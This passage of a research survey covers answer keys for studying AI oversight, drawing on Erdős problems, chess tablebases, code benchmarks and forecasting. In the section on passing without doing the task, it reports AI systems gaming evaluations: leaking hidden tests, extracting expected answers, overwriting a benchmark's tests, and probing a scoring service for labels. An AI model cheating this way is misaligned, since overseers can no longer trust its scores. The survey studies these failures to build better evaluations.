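Of the 68 statements, 50 came from Formal Conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts, that these statements may contain errors, and that it is seeking further review. The label "open" also depends on human knowledge. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant he did not know of a solution. Mathematicians have studied most of the 68 problems heavily, so an overlooked solution is less likely.

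Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts under looser conditions brought Astra's total to five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also lists solutions from any source, and that list, last updated on 29 October and unchanged in late November, covers 17 of the 68 conjectures. Many of those solutions are in manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

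Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs, which are especially valuable for studying supervision. Problem 1 concerns sets of *n* whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which no number exceeds *N* and every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős conjectured that *N* can never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction, however small, if *n* is large enough. For problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph existed, and Astra proved that it does not always exist. An expert supervisor who relied on the field's best guess would have marked both correct answers wrong. Few other sources can supply divergent items on which the experts were mistaken.

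Such items are rare, and the sample is skewed because the key covers only solved problems. The 51 unsolved conjectures provide no labels. Epoch's own runs also require the solver to write the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. One OpenAI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. A failed attempt is not evidence that the model lacked a correct argument, let alone that the conjecture is false.

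### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For each of these, Lean's kernel has verified the proof of a formal statement, while the other results have only a written argument that perhaps nobody has checked in full.

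OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Retraction Watch's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, but according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found it. Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November.

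Three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish an error rate of 0.4%, because errors come to light only when somebody reads and understands a proof. One mathematician told Infobae's source that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that have not been formalised, which are the majority.

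Researchers who want answers from this collection should use only the formalised part, and should check the formal statements first. It helps if someone else wrote the statement before the proof existed. Formal Conjectures has supplied such statements for several recent results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomial maps.

The unformalised part can supply flawed arguments. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that corrections appear as new versions while the earlier ones stay public. A researcher could give a supervisor the original version of a withdrawn manuscript and ask whether the proof is sound. The flaw would be a real, unplanned mistake by a highly capable system. The researcher would need supervisors who had not followed the news, and would have to exclude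 manuscripts revised only to correct citations.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is original. OpenAI released a Lean certificate for every result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A supervisor could not have detected this by formally checking the proofs.

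### Chess

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of every chess position with few pieces, currently up to seven including the kings. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate, marking every checkmated position as lost for the player to move. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until they produce no new results, and every remaining position is a draw. The answer follows from the rules of chess alone, even where the win takes hundreds of moves that no grandmaster can explain.

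Positions with more pieces require a chess engine, which searches some of the possible continuations and estimates who is winning. The best engines play far better than any human, but their evaluations are not proven. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on pairs of positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. Leela's scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only three to seven.

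Those figures are not error rates, because an engine can be consistently wrong. Newer engines may also do better. For most studies, the engine is still accurate enough. If a small model chooses the wrong move in 20% of positions and the engine does so in 0.5%, nearly all their disagreements will be the small model's mistakes. Once a model plays about as well as the engine, the engine is no longer a useful answer key, because either could be wrong when they disagree.

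The scoring rule deserves as much attention as the engine. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), another weak-to-strong study, counts a chess answer as correct if it matches the recorded best move. If two moves win, that rule marks one of them wrong. With a tablebase, a researcher can instead accept every move that preserves the best available result.

### Which oversight tasks have this form

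A certified key fits a real oversight task if someone can state the question exactly and a proof or checkable object would settle it. Examples include a claimed theorem about an algorithm, a security proof for an encryption scheme, and a proposed schedule that must satisfy listed constraints. Supervisors face such tasks, and AI systems already produce mathematics that few people can follow. The items can therefore be as difficult as anyone wants, which is the main advantage of this source.

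This kind of checking has narrow coverage, even within mathematics. A proof assistant's kernel cannot determine whether a definition is useful or a result is important. FrontierMath Erdős tests whether a system can solve problems, but not whether it can find good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them.

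Outside mathematics, the difficulty lies in stating what to prove. A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that engineers working on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise its specification repeatedly before it matched the behaviour they intended. For a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety, nobody knows how to write the specification. A researcher could certify the statistical calculations in such an assessment, but not the judgement that the experiments measured the right thing.

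## Code judged by running it

Researchers who need ground truth for code usually run it on chosen inputs and check the results, because proving a program correct requires an exact specification, and few programs have one. A test is a short program that does this automatically. Once a set of tests (a test suite) exists, scoring another thousand programs takes little extra work.

### How tests become an answer key

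The simplest test suite pairs inputs with the outputs a correct program must give. Programmers often see some of these tests while they work. The answer key should consist of hidden tests, because a program that only stored the visible answers would pass every visible test.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, uses hidden tests to grade code. Each task is based on a reported problem (an issue) that a developer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change to the code (a patch). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else. A patch counts as correct only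 if it passes every test in both sets. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

When a trusted program already does the task, its output can serve as the answer key in place of recorded answers. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, runs the model's query and a human-written reference query and compares the results. Any error in the reference query becomes an error in the answer key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that about 12% of BIRD's reference queries are wrong.

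A reference program also allows fuzz testing, which runs both programs on many randomly generated inputs and compares the outputs. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, so testing ten thousand inputs takes no more effort than testing ten. But the inputs must vary in ways that could expose a fault.

### Two kinds of error

A test suite can accept wrong code, and it can reject right code. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of words and returns a list containing each word once. Here are two attempts and two tests:

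```python
def unique_a(words):    # wrong: removes only neighbouring repeats
    return [w for i, w in enumerate(words)
            if i == 0 or w != words[i - 1]]

def unique_b(words):    # correct
    return sorted(set(words))

# test 1
assert unique(["a", "a", "b"]) == ["a", "b"]
# test 2
assert unique(["b", "a", "b"]) == ["b", "a"]
```

Both functions pass test 1, because the repeated words in it are next to each other. Both fail test 2, because `unique_a` returns "b" twice and `unique_b` returns the words in alphabetical order, although the task didn't specify an order. Sorting the output before comparing it would fix test 2, so that `unique_b` would pass and `unique_a` would still fail.

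In a study of supervision, both kinds of error create false divergent items, because the key marks a supervisor's correct verdict as wrong.

### Wrong code that passes

Developers mostly write tests to confirm their own fix, so they tend to leave out inputs on which a different fix would fail. In one SWE-bench task, Django, a web framework, must give a password to a database program as text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed that would fail on a password stored as a number.

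*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The system first finds lines of code that the fix affects but that no test runs, and writes tests for them. It then generates subtly wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and writes more tests to reject those patches. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

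A patch can also break a part of the program that the benchmark doesn't test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the issue, which may not cover everything a different patch might affect.

Stronger tests still mislabel some patches. Yu and colleagues derived theirs from the developer's fix and tried to remove requirements specific to that fix, but some may remain. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* used the strengthened tests to label 60 Django patches as wrong and 30 as correct, then rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. Eight patches labeled wrong were correct, in seven cases because the failing test checked a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function. Three patches labeled correct were wrong on inputs that no test included.

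That left 55 wrong patches. For 32 of them, an AI model judged that the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32, the data no longer support the study's conclusions about how a reviewer's effort affects its accuracy. The remaining 23 are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the example shows how much a finding about supervisors can depend on how strictly the tests define a correct patch.

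Fuzz testing failed more badly in KernelBench, which asks models to write GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and compares them with trusted versions on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. The tests varied the numbers in the arrays but not the arrays' size or memory layout, so a kernel that worked for only one size could pass. Some inputs could not affect the output at all. For example, one task includes a function that returns x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every random x lies between 0 and 1, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

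Zhu and colleagues arrived at the 31 points by asking a model to find flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests that would expose them. They checked those tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from one earlier project. The figure therefore describes only that project's kernels, and kernels written by another model might contain more or fewer hidden faults.

### Right code that fails

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

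In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test for the code-checking tool pylint imports a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. A developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, but the task description covered only one of them, while the tests covered all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

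The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are flawed, more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong code, since problems with very lenient tests would mostly be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently and OpenAI did not review.

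OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and engineers reviewed them separately, five to a task.

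| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks chosen for review | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Flawed, as a share of those reviewed | 59% | 70% (agents and researcher); 87% (engineers) |
| Flawed, as a share of the whole set | At least 16% | At least 27% (agents and researcher); at least 34% (engineers) |

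OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken lies between the two results for the whole set. It assumes in effect that the filter missed few faults, since nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely. The reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so such faults may be harder for AI reviewers to notice. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the entire set, which found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly strict tests. The two audits used different criteria, but both found far too many faults for the tests to serve as an answer key without further checking.

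Overly strict tests can also favor models that have memorized the solution. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the developer's fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A student that remembers the fix can score well on divergent items regardless of what its supervisor taught it.

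### Passing without doing the task

A program can pass its tests by means the task forbids. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

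| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three ways of scoring attempts that involve cheating as a robust measurement. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three methods also depend on detection, because undetected cheating counts as success.

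An answer key for code needs a rule for solutions that pass the tests by cheating, ideally written before anyone sees the results. In a study of supervision, the best rule is probably to mark these solutions as wrong, since a good supervisor should reject them, but to record them as a separate category. The study can then measure whether supervisors notice cheating separately from whether they notice honest mistakes. To apply the rule, someone has to read what the model did, which takes much more work than running tests.

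Tests are hard to hide securely. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could change. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and overwrite the files in the archive without the password. It could therefore replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

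The answers may also leak when the tests are inaccessible. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. In one experiment, the student had to judge whether programs were correct. The researchers had removed the true labels from the agents' workspace, but the agents wrote their own tests, ran the programs and submitted the results as predictions, so neither the supervisor nor the student contributed anything. Some agents also worked out labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the scoring service returned a higher score.

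If running a program reveals its label, any participant who can run programs can find that label. An experimenter who wants to know what a student has learned from its supervisor must therefore have the student predict the label without running the code. Human supervisors, by contrast, can run code in practice, and the evaluators who were misled about programs in the earlier training experiment were free to do so. Such supervisors misjudge a program when they do not think to try the inputs that would expose its faults.

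### Tests and maintainers' decisions

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit for use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

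The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their decisions are inconsistent. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The difference was 35 points before the adjustment.

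The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the first two suggest that the tests accepted code that does not work. Researchers studying whether supervisors can judge correctness should therefore use the reasons instead of the decisions. METR also notes that the models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a single attempt with no feedback, and that the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks.

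METR also had the maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, despite the apparent conflict, because OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether they had rejected the particular patch the maintainer was reviewing. A test can be too strict even if nobody has yet submitted a correct patch that it would reject. METR's estimate is also very uncertain because it covers only 27 issues.

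Maintainers also sometimes accept fixes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents that were meant to improve software performance. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, and 9 gave no significant gain or made performance worse. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not have shown that the fix worked. For this kind of work, neither passing tests nor a maintainer's approval is a reliable label on its own.

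Security is particularly hard to test because a secure program must withstand inputs that its developer never imagined. For example, a login page that inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command works for ordinary names and passwords but fails when someone types part of a command. Tests can rule out only the particular attacks they try. AI reviewers do not yet seem to be an adequate substitute for testing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* cites an earlier experiment in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy at detecting adversarial security patches.

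Running tests also cannot determine what the user wanted. One BIRD question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns just one. Whoever wrote the reference query chose between them, and the benchmark will mark the other query wrong whenever the data contain a tie. Deciding which reading the user intended is a fuzzy task, even though the resulting code is easy to run.

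### Using tested code to study a supervisor

Patches that pass the original SWE-bench tests but fail stronger ones are useful divergent items for a supervisor who relies on the original tests. AI agents made these mistakes while trying to solve real issues, so nobody had to invent them. The patches also fool AI reviewers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested three Claude models as reviewers at three effort settings each, and every combination accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even though the reviewers could write and run their own tests.

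Before using such a patch as a wrong item, a researcher should find a specific input that the issue clearly covers and on which the patch fails. This would exclude many candidates, perhaps more than half if the 32 doubtful cases out of 55 are typical. Correct items also need a human check, because passing stronger tests is evidence only about the inputs in those tests.

That checking takes most of the effort. The audit of SWE-bench Pro alone required about 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each of 286 tasks, in addition to the work of the agents and the researcher. The method also covers only behaviour that can be observed by running a program, though that includes a large share of the work people now give to AI agents.

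Code resembles the real oversight gap more closely than chess or competition mathematics does, because people already rely on AI-written programs they have not fully read. However, the code to be judged in these benchmarks is much shorter than the million lines that Burns and colleagues had in mind. The human fixes in METR's sample changed an average of about 17 lines, and those in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, according to Yu and colleagues. A supervisor can read a fix of either length in one sitting, but could not read a million lines that way.

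## Forecasts and experiments whose results are not yet known

Questions about the future are hard for every human supervisor, even without a time limit or withheld text, and their answers can be checked later. For example, no supervisor can look up today whether a central bank will cut interest rates next March, but anyone will be able to in April. A model cannot have memorised the answers either. Forecasters call the event or publication that settles a question its resolution.

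### From question to score

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the gold standard as running a forecaster on unresolved questions, waiting, and then scoring it. In a study of supervision, this takes five steps:

1. Write a question with a definite answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a blog post, recommends asking whether NASA's GISTEMP data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record, instead of whether 2027 will be especially hot.
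2. Fix the resolution rule: which source settles the question, on what date, and what happens if the source revises its figures or stops publishing.
3. Record everyone's answers as probabilities before anyone can know the outcome. The supervisor should answer twice, before and after seeing the model's argument.
4. Wait for the resolution.
5. Score every forecast against the outcome.

The supervisor's two answers show whether the model's argument brought the supervisor closer to the truth or only made them more confident.

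The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they really believe. Suppose a supervisor gives a drug trial a 60% chance of success and a model gives it 70%.

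| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Model (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Model's advantage | 0.07 | −0.13 |

One trial cannot show whose forecast was right. If the true chance of success was 70%, trials like this fail three times in ten, and the model gets the worse score each time. It scores better by 0.07 when a trial succeeds and worse by 0.13 when one fails, so its advantage appears only in the average over many trials, where it is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per trial.

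Researchers should pick divergent forecasting questions before they resolve, choosing those on which the student's and supervisor's forecasts differ widely. The answer key records only what happened, not the probability a careful forecaster should have given, so selecting the questions on which the supervisor turned out to be wrong can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose each of 1,000 events has a 70% chance of happening, and the supervisor forecasts 70% for each. About 300 of the events will not happen. On those 300, a student that says 50% to everything has a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with the supervisor's 0.49. Over all 1,000, the student's error is still 0.25, but the supervisor's is only 0.21.

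Calibration is a common alternative measure. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Paleka and colleagues use a conclave of 100 cardinals to explain why good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each looks badly calibrated when one of the five wins, but made the more useful forecast. The Brier score correctly gives the second forecast a better (lower) score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

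One weakness of the Brier score is that skill at predicting rare events barely affects it. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events and modest skill on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, which looks better. Researchers who care about rare, serious failures should therefore report those questions separately.

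### How many questions a comparison needs

In the drug-trial example, the model's advantage averages 0.01 but varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Rounding that up to 0.1, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 = 784$$

independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many questions.

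Published comparisons are often much smaller. Good Judgment, a company that supplies forecasts by people with strong track records, compared them with prices on the betting site Polymarket from the day before the 2026 US elections. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores over 16 races of 0.086 for Good Judgment and 0.101 for Polymarket. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest difference that 16 independent questions could reliably detect is about 0.07. The Alaska race was still too close to call, and a different winner there would have widened the gap from 0.015 to 0.022.

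The 16 races are not independent either, because a national shift towards one party affects many of them at once. If questions come in groups of $m$, and score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of questions required rises by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the requirement from 784 questions to about 2,200.

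Questions that depend on the same event also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while one who assumes a winner will do very badly half the time and very well the other half. With many competitors, the top place will probably go to a lucky gambler. Testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates prevents any single event from affecting all the results.

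### Asking about the recent past

Hundreds of forecasting questions can take months or years to resolve, so many researchers use backtests, which ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends. The researcher already knows the outcomes and can score the answers at once. The method works only if the model has no information from after that date, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways such information leaks.

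When a test uses only questions that have already resolved, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

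Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate on the yes/no questions in that set.

Search tools can also reveal information from after the test date. Forecasting systems need recent news, so researchers limit searches to pages from before that date, but search engines often get dates wrong. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although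 the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Researchers can avoid most of this by searching a fixed archive of reliably dated pages with an older ranking method, though the results may be less useful.

The stated end of a model's training data is also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November instead, the model produced the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since news reports in October already discussed a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody adds newer facts to its system prompt.

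In a study of supervision, a student that remembers outcomes distorts the score on divergent items, just as a student that remembers code fixes does. Human supervisors may also remember the event, since they have no cutoff date. Backtests therefore suit experiments in which a smaller model is the supervisor, or questions too obscure for people to have followed.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Every two weeks, the organisers release 1,000 questions, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts. Half are ordinary questions, and half are about pairs of those questions, such as the chance that both events happen.

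The benchmark's questions come from regularly updated datasets and from betting and forecasting sites. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates, for example to ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each dataset question has eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years away. Until a question from a betting or forecasting site resolves, the benchmark scores a forecast by its distance from the site's latest crowd forecast. That crowd forecast is only an aggregate of human opinion, and a model that copies it will score almost perfectly, so a study of supervision should use only resolved questions.

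In 2024 the organisers gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models then improved quickly, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd by October 2025.

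In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Tests of whether the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore do not rule out equal accuracy, but they do not show it either. The institute adds that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

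*Not So Fast* objects to the comparison, but it comes from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead. The company argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone, when discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. This is only partly fair, since Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through the nine-day exercise. The company's objection that models can copy market prices is stronger, because ForecastBench gives models those prices and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the ones it saw.

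In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether anyone improves on those prices. By 11 August, ForecastBench had scored 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did better by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A high score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the crowd's forecast and scoring only the improvement on it.

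A competition with fresh human forecasts gives a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the scale used by Metaculus, which runs the competition. With a p-value of 0.935, the difference could easily be due to chance, although four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. The previous season's comparison used only 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

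People can no longer reliably correct the best systems' forecasts, which matters more for supervision than who is slightly ahead. Once the outcome is known, it can be used to grade a forecast even if no one is better than the model at forecasting, whereas grading by an expert panel depends on the experts being better.

### Research results the model has not seen

Forecasts about elections and prices differ from the judgements that most worry safety researchers, such as what a set of experiments implies. Research finished after a model's training cutoff involves judgements more like these. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI agent the meeting notes, code and drafts from partway through such a project, then comparing how well the agent and human researchers continue it. They also propose having non-experts work on already solved problems with an agent's help, to test which team structures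 and review methods lead to the correct result. Older, weaker models have earlier cutoffs, so there is more finished research to test them on.

A simpler version requires only predictions. The researcher describes an experiment without its result, records what the supervisor and the model expect, and checks both predictions against the measured result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues had models and human experts predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Comparing two ideas this way gives a definite answer to which project is worth pursuing, a question researchers usually settle by judgement.

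Published results probably have the same bias as news reports, because papers tend to present methods that worked. If every pair contains a new method and the older one it reportedly beats, a model can do well by always choosing the new one. Pairing new methods with each other avoids this shortcut. Better still, a laboratory can collect predictions before it runs its own experiments and include every result, even the disappointing ones. The results cannot leak because they do not exist yet, and many experiments take days or weeks instead of years.

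Someone who reads a paper has to predict what the experiment will show and judge whether it measured the right thing, but the measured result can only check the prediction. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training a model to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model will learn to predict a misleading number.

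### Predicting an expert's verdict

Some questions have no event that will settle them. For these, researchers can ask forecasters to predict what a trusted expert would conclude after a proper investigation, then have the expert investigate a random selection of the questions. The forecasters do not know which questions the expert will investigate, so they have reason to try equally hard on all of them. An expert with time for ten questions can therefore provide an unbiased estimate of a forecaster's accuracy on a hundred.

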